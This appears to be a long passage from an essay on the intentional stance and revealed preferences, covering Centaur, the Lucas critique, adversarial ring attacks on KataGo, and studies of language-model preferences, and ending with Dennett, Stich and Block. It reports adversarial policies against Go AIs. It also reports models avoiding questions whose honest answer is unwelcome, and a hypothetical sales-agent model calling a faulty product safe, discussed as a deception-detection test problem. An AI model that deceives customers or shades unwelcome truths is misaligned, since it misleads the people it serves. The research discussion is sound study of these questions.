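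The unrestricted network improved on prospect theory by about 25 problems in a thousand, mainly because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other. A person who chooses this way has no fixed utility for each gamble, and may not even have a consistent ranking. But the researchers could learn little from the network about how people choose, so they built the mixture, which has two value curves and two weight curves and learns which to use for which problems. One of the value curves gives losses extra weight, as Kahneman and Tversky had proposed. The mixture is nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network and needs less data.

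A model that predicts choices well on one set of gambles may not do so on another. According to TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions*, some of the networks that were most accurate on the 2021 data failed to predict people's choices in smaller psychological experiments.

### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict almost every kind of choice with a single model. They trained Llama, Meta's language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, has no part labelled as a utility or a preference. It uses the instructions and everything a participant has done so far to assign a probability to each possible next response.

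The researchers tested Centaur on participants they had left out of the training. They scored its predictions in the same way as the yellow triangle's paths, but averaged the scores over responses. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58, where lower is better. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent for the response a participant gave. Centaur scored better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had built such a model.

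Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialised model. Another offered people three options in a task that Centaur had seen only with two, and Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98.

Much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models on Peterson and colleagues' gambles came from having each participant's earlier choices as input. When Binz and colleagues gave it each problem separately, it only matched those models. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports a similar result more generally. Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the earlier choices.

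Knowing what someone did last is often enough to predict what they will do next. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often until the 50th turn, when the payout rates swap without warning, and the player notices and changes sides on turn 55. A rule that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right for 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the rule plays in the player's place and starts on the left machine, it will never switch, because it only repeats its own last choice.

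*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a task like this to test whether Centaur could behave like a person as well as predict one. Playing by itself, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed sides. The original Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more realistically. A simple learning program, not people, made the choices in this task, so it is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the other tasks. In one of those, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people in the same task, but a player can match people's earnings without responding to the number of turns as they do.

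*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test in which researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants better than specialised models did on all four tasks tested, though less well than with the proper instructions. The researchers conclude that it does not really understand instructions. But the transcripts still showed people giving other answers, so a sensible observer would also have expected them to keep ignoring the order. A fairer test would be to give people the new instructions too and see whether Centaur predicts how their answers change.

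### Whether anything is left of preference

If a model that leaves out preferences predicts choices better than one that includes them, an instrumentalist has a reason to use it. But Friedman would also ask how much complexity the extra accuracy requires. Centaur has 70 billion adjustable numbers, while the shopper's ranking has three entries and is enough for the café to predict what she will order when the tea runs out.

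A short description can sometimes predict choices as well as Centaur. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used a second language model to suggest a rule, then improved it by looking at choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. Under the final rule, people partly count the favourable ratings and partly trust the best expert. Its score for fit was 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The researchers improved the rule using some of the same choices they scored it on, so it still needs a test on new people.

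Economists also disagree about what a preference is. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) regard preferences as summaries of choices. They argue that economic models make no claims about the brain, so brain scans cannot refute them. Econlib (2006) partly agrees, since a study of cats could not refute a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

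Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, a form of realism about beliefs and desires. They hold that preferences are real states of mind, and that economists can infer them from behaviour as physicists infer electrons from observations. They also deny that economists should explain choices by brain processes instead. On their view, two people with quite different brain activity could share a preference, much as McCarthy's three beliefs fit thermostats with different mechanisms.

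Hausman, who also takes preferences to be mental states, points out that choices depend on beliefs as well. In Shakespeare's play, Romeo takes poison when he could have run away with Juliet, who is still alive. He thinks she is dead, so his choice does not reveal a preference for death over life with her. If a messenger had told him the truth in time, he would have put the poison down. Someone who recorded only the options Romeo really had would predict that he would drink it even then.

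Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that economists already allow for beliefs and can infer them from choices, such as the bets people accept. This works if there are enough choices to observe, but often there are too few, and a single action fits many combinations of belief and preference. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect no rain, or may not mind getting wet. Asking him what he believes would be quicker. People may be wrong about their own motives, but if the aim is to predict, there seems to be no good reason to exclude what they say.

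Peterson and colleagues' results are a problem for both sides. If the value of a gamble depends on the alternatives offered with it, a choice does not simply reveal an existing, settled state of mind, and a ranking that summarises someone's past choices will be a poor guide when the options change.

### When the policy changes

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of whole economies used at the time made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, the link between prayer and rain in Murcia could not be used to predict what would happen without the prayers. The models relied on people continuing to respond to events as they had before. But people choose their responses partly based on what they expect, and a new policy can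 change those expectations.

One of his examples is household spending. Suppose households spend 90 per cent of what they regard as their lasting income, a kind of average of what they expect to earn over the years, with later years counting for less. In the past they could not tell which changes in income would last, so they judged from this year's income and that of earlier years. A statistician who has watched them for long enough will find an equation that predicts their spending well. With plausible numbers (each future year counts 5 per cent less than the one before, and the weight on past incomes falls by 40 per cent with each year further back), the equation predicts that an extra $100 of income this year raises this year's spending by about $39.

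Now suppose the government announces an extra $100 a year for ever. Households that believe it know at once that their lasting income has risen by $100, so they spend $90 more. If the government announces a single payment of $100 instead, their lasting income rises by $5 and they spend $4.50 more this year. The old equation predicts $39 of extra spending in both cases, because it contains only present and past incomes. We get the right answers by working out what the households want and now expect, as in Dennett's four steps.

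The same reasoning applies to a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. A company that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now, but economists had estimated the credit's effect as if companies expected it to last. Lucas calculated that if companies knew the credit would usually last a year and return after about five years, its effect each time it came into force could be about 4.5 times the estimate.

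Lucas's most influential example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. Some economists concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, producers make more when prices rise unexpectedly because they mistake a general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. If inflation is always high, they come to expect it and stop making the mistake. Output then returns to normal, and the old curve no longer holds, even though it would have fitted past data well.

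If a government changes policy without warning, nobody can say what people will expect, so Lucas concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell citizens their plans in advance. Keynesian economists, who favoured using government spending and taxes to steady the economy, doubted that changed expectations explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas's examples show that a fitted pattern can fail, but not how often or by how much.

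Describing people as choosers can still lead to wrong predictions when their options change, if the description is only a pattern fitted to past choices. A café might use last year's sales to estimate the utility of each of its coffees, then add a very expensive one to the menu. If customers judge each coffee partly by the others on offer, as Peterson and colleagues found with gambles, some may switch from the cheapest coffee to the next one up, even though neither coffee has changed in price or taste.

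## Chess programs and language models

Someone who plays a chess program for the first time hasn't seen any of its past choices, but can still predict a good deal about its moves by assuming that it wants to win. A player typically has about 35 legal moves. Dennett guesses that only half a dozen or so have any merit, and a program that wants to win should choose one of those.

If all 35 moves were equally likely, recording which one the program played would take log₂ 35 = 5.1 bits. With six equally likely moves, it would take log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits. By assuming the program wants to win, a predictor therefore removes about half the uncertainty without knowing its code. Even if one move in ten fell outside the six, and the predictor allowed for this, the average would rise only to 3.3 bits.

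The same assumption lets you predict what a program will do if someone changes the position. In another of Dennett's examples, a program leaves your knight alone because it "knows" that taking it would later lose a rook. If you remove the piece that threatens the rook, you should expect the program to take the knight.

A chess program's moves could be predicted exactly from its code, without any mention of goals. But the only practical way to do this is to run the code, which means letting a second copy of the program play.

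However, the program wants to win only in a narrow sense. If you announced that the winner would be whoever lost all their pieces first, a person who wanted to win would start giving pieces away, but an ordinary chess program would go on protecting its own.

### A Go network that only reacts

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, plays better than the best humans. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates KataGo's chance of winning. KataGo normally uses these numbers to search through many possible continuations before it moves.

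If you turn off the search, the network picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. It is still about as good as one of the hundred best players in Europe, because KataGo trained by playing against itself, and the training adjusted the network to imitate the moves that the search had chosen. The network now reproduces in one step much of what KataGo found by looking ahead.

We can therefore predict the network as we would a player who looks ahead. If we threaten one of its groups, we can expect it to defend the group or take something more valuable elsewhere. These moves may have nothing in common except that they help it win, so they meet Bennett's unity condition much better than the thermostat's single signal does. A table of responses, like the one Orseau and colleagues used for their triangle, would need an entry for each of about 10¹⁷² positions, so nobody could use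 it to make a prediction. Philosophers can still ask whether something that worked from such a table would be an agent.

### How odd strategies beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found positions where this way of predicting KataGo fails badly. They trained a second network, the attacker, in games against copies of KataGo that did not learn, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

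The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after about a thousandth of KataGo's training. It left stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

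They trained another attacker against this patched version, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
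| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. Yet the attacker plays so badly in general that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attacker's trick from its games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without a computer's help.

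From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest version. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against that version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against an attacker trained to overcome it. The defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

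| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| Using a different kind of network, a transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program with nine rounds of training when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096.

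*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a network combining the usual design with transformer layers reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy, so an attacker trained against the new network would be a harder test.

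### Whether KataGo understands Go and wants to win

KataGo's losses to the ring attack are consistent with its wanting to win. In these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring. Its moves are what we would expect from a player who wants to win but wrongly believes that the ring is safe.

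Attributing this false belief to KataGo also led to successful new predictions, because people went on to use rings to beat several other Go programs. This helps answer the objection that we chose the belief to fit the result, as Dennett chose the lectern's. The belief also has the kind of special history that Dennett requires of a false belief. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on defences, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare when the program plays itself. KataGo therefore had few chances to learn about them, and what it learned from ordinary fights did not carry over.

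The claim that KataGo understands the game is harder to defend. KataGo missed a danger that a beginner can learn to see, although anyone who had watched it beat professionals would have expected it to see it too. People who understand why one ring is in danger can easily recognise the same danger in a ring of a different shape, but the retrained versions of KataGo often could not. A person who had lost three games to the same trick would also be suspicious in the fourth, whereas KataGo's network does not change between games.

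Another attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. It won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 positions per move. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. A player who understood the rule would judge the positions differently after the change, so the test identifies something specific that KataGo does not understand.

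It is therefore reasonable to say that KataGo wants to win and understands most positions that come up in ordinary games. This description is a good basis for predicting those games, but not for predicting that KataGo will beat someone who has studied its mistakes.

### Fitting preferences to a language model's choices

Programmers give a chess program its goal. Companies train language models to continue text and then to give helpful answers, but nobody deliberately gives the models a ranking of countries or tasks. Researchers have still tried to find out what the models prefer, much as economists study shoppers' preferences.

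*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports how 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less likely to choose A over B and B over C but C over A, and a single scale of utilities fitted their choices better than those of smaller models.

Such a scale can predict new answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between policies, and choose whose lives to save among people of different nationalities or religions, or among animals of different species. They worked out each model's utilities from some of its choices, then used those utilities to predict choices they had set aside. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

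These choices had no consequences for the models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models were usually more likely to choose a shorter version of a tedious task, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

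The researchers also had models choose which of two questions to answer, and scored the questions in the same way as chess players. If one question's score is *d* points higher than another's, the probability that the model chooses it is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a typical model, the most and least popular kinds of question were more than 600 points apart, so it would choose the more popular kind about 97 per cent of the time. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, and a model would choose them over the similar ones only about 14 per cent of the time.

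The best evidence for attributing preferences to language models is that the attributions predict choices that affect what the model does next, and the design stance doesn't obviously predict the same choices. For example, training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so we might expect them not to object to it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues suggest that the aims of training don't easily explain many of the preferences they found. However, they did not trace how training produced these preferences, so a better account of training might still predict the models' choices without mentioning preferences.

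### Rewording the question

Whether an option comes first or second also strongly affects how likely some models are to choose it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues randomized the order and removed this effect from their scores, but anyone predicting a single answer has to account for it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain why. When a model answers with a single label, such as A or B, it first gives each label a numerical score *v*. The probability of A is then

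P(A) = e^*v*(A)/(e^*v*(A) + e^*v*(B)),

which is a standard formula in economics for choices based on utility. We could therefore call the scores utilities, but any model that answers this way has such scores, just as any lectern can have a wish to stay put. They only tell us about a preference if they depend on what the options are and not on how someone presents them.

Suppose a model's score for an option is 1 higher if it is a safe investment rather than a risky one, and 1.5 higher if it is labelled A. If the safe investment is labelled A, the model chooses it 92 per cent of the time. If you swap the labels, the model chooses the safe investment only 38 per cent of the time. The paper finds that being consistent about economic matters is clearly distinct from ignoring irrelevant features of the question, so a model may do well at one without the other.

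Rewording a prompt often changes a language model's answers less than changing the setting does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), researchers asked a version of Llama which of two countries it preferred, then repeated the experiment with paraphrased instructions, collecting 63,000 answers for each wording. The paraphrases changed its preferences far less than changing the setting did, for example from a news article to a Reddit post or a school essay.

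But small effects of wording can add up. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a 62-item political questionnaire with their answers to a paraphrase of it. The correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94, so a model that agreed strongly with an item usually agreed with the paraphrase too. Yet the economic score of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, differed between languages by 2.125 points on the official wording and hardly at all on the paraphrase. Some other models differed consistently between Spanish and English only on the paraphrase. Someone who knows a model's answers to one version can predict most of its answers to the other, but should be cautious about saying that the model is more left-wing in Spanish.

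### When a preference does not motivate

We expect people to work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this is true of language models. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked this outcome among the highest in one version of the instructions and among the lowest in the other. Other models then judged which piece of work was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

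The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. When the instructions stressed how important it was to do well, the work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done without that encouragement, which shows that the models could do better and the judges could tell the difference. The models did worse work when offered a harmful outcome than when no outcome was mentioned, so they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

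The utilities that predicted 94 per cent of choices between outcomes did not usefully predict how well a model would write to bring one of those outcomes about. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may try equally hard for any acceptable cause, but neither assumption was part of the original attribution of preferences. To an instrumentalist, this failed prediction is a stronger argument against attributing preferences than any claim about what language models are like inside.

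*AI and World Models* (2026) says that language models have no beliefs or feelings, and that we think they do because we habitually assume that anything we can talk to has a mind. Like Searle's objection to the thermostat, this could be true even if attributing beliefs and feelings to a model predicted every answer it gave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that the intentional stance can be useful for predicting language models, but says that claiming they really have intentions requires separate evidence. A realist about beliefs and desires should agree, while Dennett would say that sufficiently reliable and varied predictions are the evidence.

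### Whose beliefs they are

Another view is that the beliefs belong to a character the model is playing. If you ask a language model to answer as a ship's captain in 1850, it may say the fastest way from London to New York is by steamship. We can predict this from what such a captain would believe, although the same model would recommend flying if you asked it for travel advice today.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses why it is harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose we tell a model that it is a sales agent for a struggling company, and it says that a faulty product is safe. It may be trying to deceive the customer, or it may be continuing a story about a dishonest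 agent. To find out, we could keep the facts and its incentives the same but remove the details that suggest a story. If it still says the product is safe when that helps it make a sale, but admits the fault when it has nothing to gain, deception becomes the better explanation.

The character view fits some of the other results. A journalist and a Reddit user might well express different opinions about the same countries. Zhou and Ackerman also found that telling a model it was "world-class" at a task produced better work than telling it that it was "skilled" in 61.2 per cent of comparisons. Telling the model who it was seems to have affected its work more than offering it something it was supposed to want.

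However, the view predicts new answers only if we say in advance which character the instructions call for. The character also can't explain everything the model does. An actor playing Romeo drinks the poison because of what Romeo believes, but if the theatre catches fire, we need to know what the actor believes to predict what he will do. Similarly, a habit of choosing whichever option comes first probably belongs to the model rather than to a character, especially if it persists when we change the role.

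### Whether the attributions hold in unfamiliar conditions

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by an agent, but objects to relying on it in arguments about the dangers of AI. Many of these arguments predict that an AI system will do something new and disastrous after its release because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, we have checked this only in the conditions observed so far. None of those conditions involved human extinction, so Shah asks why we should expect the stance to keep working in conditions that do.

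Shah's objection also applies to reassuring predictions. A model that has always acted as if it wanted to help may not do so in a situation unlike any its developers have tested. Calling it helpful summarises its past behaviour, but does not explain why it behaved that way or show whether the reason will still apply.

KataGo is a real example of the problem. Before 2022, the description "it understands Go and wants to win" fitted a very large number of games, but gave no reason to expect that rings would be different. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities failed similarly when used to predict effort instead of choices. Shah thinks we need more than the stance, such as details of how a system works, trends in how similar systems behave, or an analysis of what behaviour its training tends to produce.

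One reply is that we can add this knowledge to the stance. We can still describe a system by its goals and beliefs, but choose ones that fit what we know about its mechanism and training, and require them to predict its behaviour in new conditions. For example, KataGo's training history suggests that its beliefs will be least reliable in positions that rarely come up when it plays itself. We can then use the stance to predict that, in such a position, it will play confidently for a win elsewhere while its opponent surrounds the ring.

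This seems right, but it supports Shah's main point, because the new prediction depends on the knowledge we added. That knowledge can also be wrong. KataGo's developer had suggested that its kind of network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. If that were the whole explanation, a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, should have been safe, but the one Tseng and colleagues built also lost to the ring attack.

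## People as a Martian physicist would see them

Knowing how KataGo works made it easier to predict where it would blunder. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if someone knew everything about how people work. Dennett describes Nozick's imaginary observers as Martians who understand us as well as clever engineers understand simple thermostats. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and buildings, and they can calculate the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index days in advance without ever needing to suppose that anyone wants or believes anything.

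If people are believers only because the intentional stance is the best way to predict them, the Martians seem entitled to say that we have no beliefs. We would count as believers for one another but not for them. A pure instrumentalist can accept this, because a tool one person needs may be useless to another, but Dennett can't, because he holds that how well the stance works on something is an objective fact.

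### What the Martians would miss

Dennett's reply begins with a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians calculate exactly how the broker's fingers will move and vocal cords will vibrate. But the broker could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the market would have behaved the same way. Dennett compares these alternatives to different makes of spark plug that fit the same socket. If the Martians do not see that all of them are ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a pattern in the world they are observing.

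The Martians could answer that they can calculate any of these cases too. If the broker had a sore throat and whispered, they would correctly predict that the market would do the same as before. They could get every forecast right, even about an intervention, but they couldn't tell, before calculating, which changes matter. Saying "sell" instead of "buy" would reverse the order, even though it might alter the sound less than a sore throat would.

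In Dennett's second example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after the telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. The human hears her side of the call and gathers that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and that she has asked for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after following the car through every junction, including one five miles away where the driver must brake to avoid a collision. The human knew nothing about that junction, so the human's correct prediction would look like magic to the Martian.

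The human's forecast works because the driver will adjust to most obstacles on the way. If roadworks close the usual route, he will take another, and if one shop has no wine, he may try the next. The Martian would have to calculate each journey afresh. The human would change the forecast at once, though, if Mrs Gardner rang back to cancel dinner.

Dennett admits a flaw in the story: a Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He suggests fixing this by disguising the human as a Martian. When he gave the paper in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could also use physics to predict what the human would say. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that something with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it. Dennett thereby concedes that the Martian can make the prediction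 and lacks only an explanation. Someone who cared only about accuracy and had unlimited computing power would have no use for the intentional stance.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say more exactly what the Martians miss. He printed a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. He then printed it again with various amounts of "noise", meaning that a program changed some of the dots at random.

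Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than a full listing. Dennett says a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. For these pictures, the shorter description is "five bars, with the following exceptions".

If the program changed nine dots, we could list where they are. Each position takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 90. This simple method saves nothing once there are about 90 exceptions, but there are better codes. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the best possible code needs on average

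900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

bits for the exceptions, plus a few bits to describe the bars.

| Share of dots changed | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Mentioning the bars still shortens the description when a third of the dots are wrong, so the pattern is real despite the errors. When half the dots are wrong, the bars are gone, and mentioning them only makes the description longer.

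Dennett argues that we can't shorten the message by calling one picture "A" and sending that letter, because the code would need a name for every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so a typical name would be as long as the full listing. We can apply the same argument to the lectern. Its wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world seems a short description only if we leave out the information needed to pick that wish from all the others it might have had.

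A short description of past data may still be a fluke, especially if we have tried thousands of descriptions. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse warns that people are on a "hair-trigger" for patterns, the Santa Fe Institute reports. In one of his examples, a team scanned the brain of a dead salmon and found what looked like activity. We can guard against such flukes by checking whether the pattern also shortens the description of data that nobody used to find it.

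Dennett's next example puts us in the Martians' position. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. That rule is the whole physics of this world, and anyone can apply it without error. Some groups of cells are worth naming, such as the "glider", which has five cells and reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

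One could build a computer out of gliders and similar parts, using about 10¹³ cells, and program it to play chess against itself. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell hundreds of thousands of times. Or we could notice that it is playing chess and look for White's best move, which a good player can do in their head. This is riskier, because the program may play badly or a stray glider may hit the machine and wreck it, but it takes far less work.

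The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern in human behaviour so much better than beliefs and desires that scientists will drop them. Dennett accepts that this could happen but points out that greater accuracy would not be enough, because a description nearly as long as the full listing would be too laborious to use.

### Two imperfect patterns at once

Suppose Jones and Brown make one-dollar bets at even odds on the colour of the next dot. Jones knows about the bars and is right 67 per cent of the time, so he makes 34 cents a bet on average. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he is right 95 per cent of the time and averages 90 cents a bet. But Brown's method takes longer, and if Jones can place three bets while Brown places one, Jones makes $1.02 to Brown's 90 cents. Dennett counts both patterns as real because a person would not get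 rich by betting on an illusion.

Brown's pattern includes Jones's, but Dennett thinks two real patterns can also conflict. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. In 100 forecasts, both are right 70 times and both are wrong 10 times. They disagree in the other 20, and each is right in half of those, with no pattern to which of them is right. Each is therefore right 80 per cent of the time. It helps to consult both, because they are right seven times in eight when they agree, but when they disagree, choosing between them is no better than tossing a coin. Dennett holds that there would then be no further fact about which description gives Ella's real beliefs.

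Dennett applies this even to a case in which Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown treated his own wrong prediction about what she would order for dinner. Dennett grants that a close enough look at the moments before her death would have supported Brown's prediction, but says this would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. The concession helps the realist, who can say that whatever settled what Ella did may also have settled what she wanted. Dennett could answer that those details might explain her act without matching either man's list of her beliefs.

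The philosopher Donald Davidson thought differences between such interpretations were harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett objects that the two scales never lead anyone to expect different weather, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes expect different actions.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Bennett agrees that if no evidence could settle whether an animal believes one thing or another, there is no hidden fact about which it believes. But more evidence often helps. In Bennett's example, an animal that snaps at both flies and bark may want flies or anything small and dark. If it also hunts flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we can conclude that it wants flies and sometimes mistakes bark for them. In 1981 Dennett himself thought that radically different but equally good interpretations of a person were a negligible risk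 in practice. He cited McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, in which a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

### People who reason badly

Dennett's best answer to Stich's objection that people are often irrational is to treat errors as noise. In one of Stich's examples, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. Someone who assumed the boy was rational would have to suppose he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is cheating. Most of us would suppose he is not very good at sums.

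You can use that explanation to predict what he will do. Suppose he always forgets to carry. Two cups at 38 cents cost 76 cents, but he makes it 66, so he gives you 34 cents change from a dollar instead of 24. If you persuade him to charge 32 cents a cup, he will have nothing to carry and will give you the right change. A cheat would not give you ten cents too much, and an ideal reasoner would get both sums right.

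Dennett has written that we cannot coherently describe the beliefs of someone who contradicts himself. Stich replies that if this were so, psychologists' research on reasoning and many ordinary excuses would make no sense. He imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but nobody knew the data implied it until a mathematician proved it six months later. Nobody would blame Oscar for missing the implication, although an ideal reasoner would have seen it.

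Otto, a junior employee, has a worse excuse. He had memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashed, and he saw it flash, but he says it never occurred to him to give the order. We would suspect him of hiding something. Stich concludes that we measure people against ourselves, not an ideal. We can easily imagine failing as Oscar did, but not as Otto says he did.

Dennett sometimes replies that natural selection has designed us to believe what we should. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, not true ones. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about food, but it may live longer.

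A better reply is to allow for known weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Dennett once compared setting a permitted level of error to a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn such corrections from experience, but insisted that they add them to a framework of ideal rationality. "Rational, with some noise" describes the boy poorly, because his mistakes depend predictably on the price.

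Stich's objection therefore counts against Dennett's reliance on ideal rationality, but not against the instrumental view. An instrumentalist can use any model that predicts what the boy does, including one in which he can't carry digits in arithmetic, just as economists could try other theories when expected utility theory failed.

### Machines and puppets that behave like believers

Another objection concerns things that behave faultlessly but seem to have the wrong insides. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence.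 After your next remark, it picks one that begins with those three sentences, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha.

He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. You might think the man was a genius until you learned how he did it. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun.

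Nobody could build this machine. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable. One conceivable exception refutes the claim that being intelligent simply means being able to respond sensibly.

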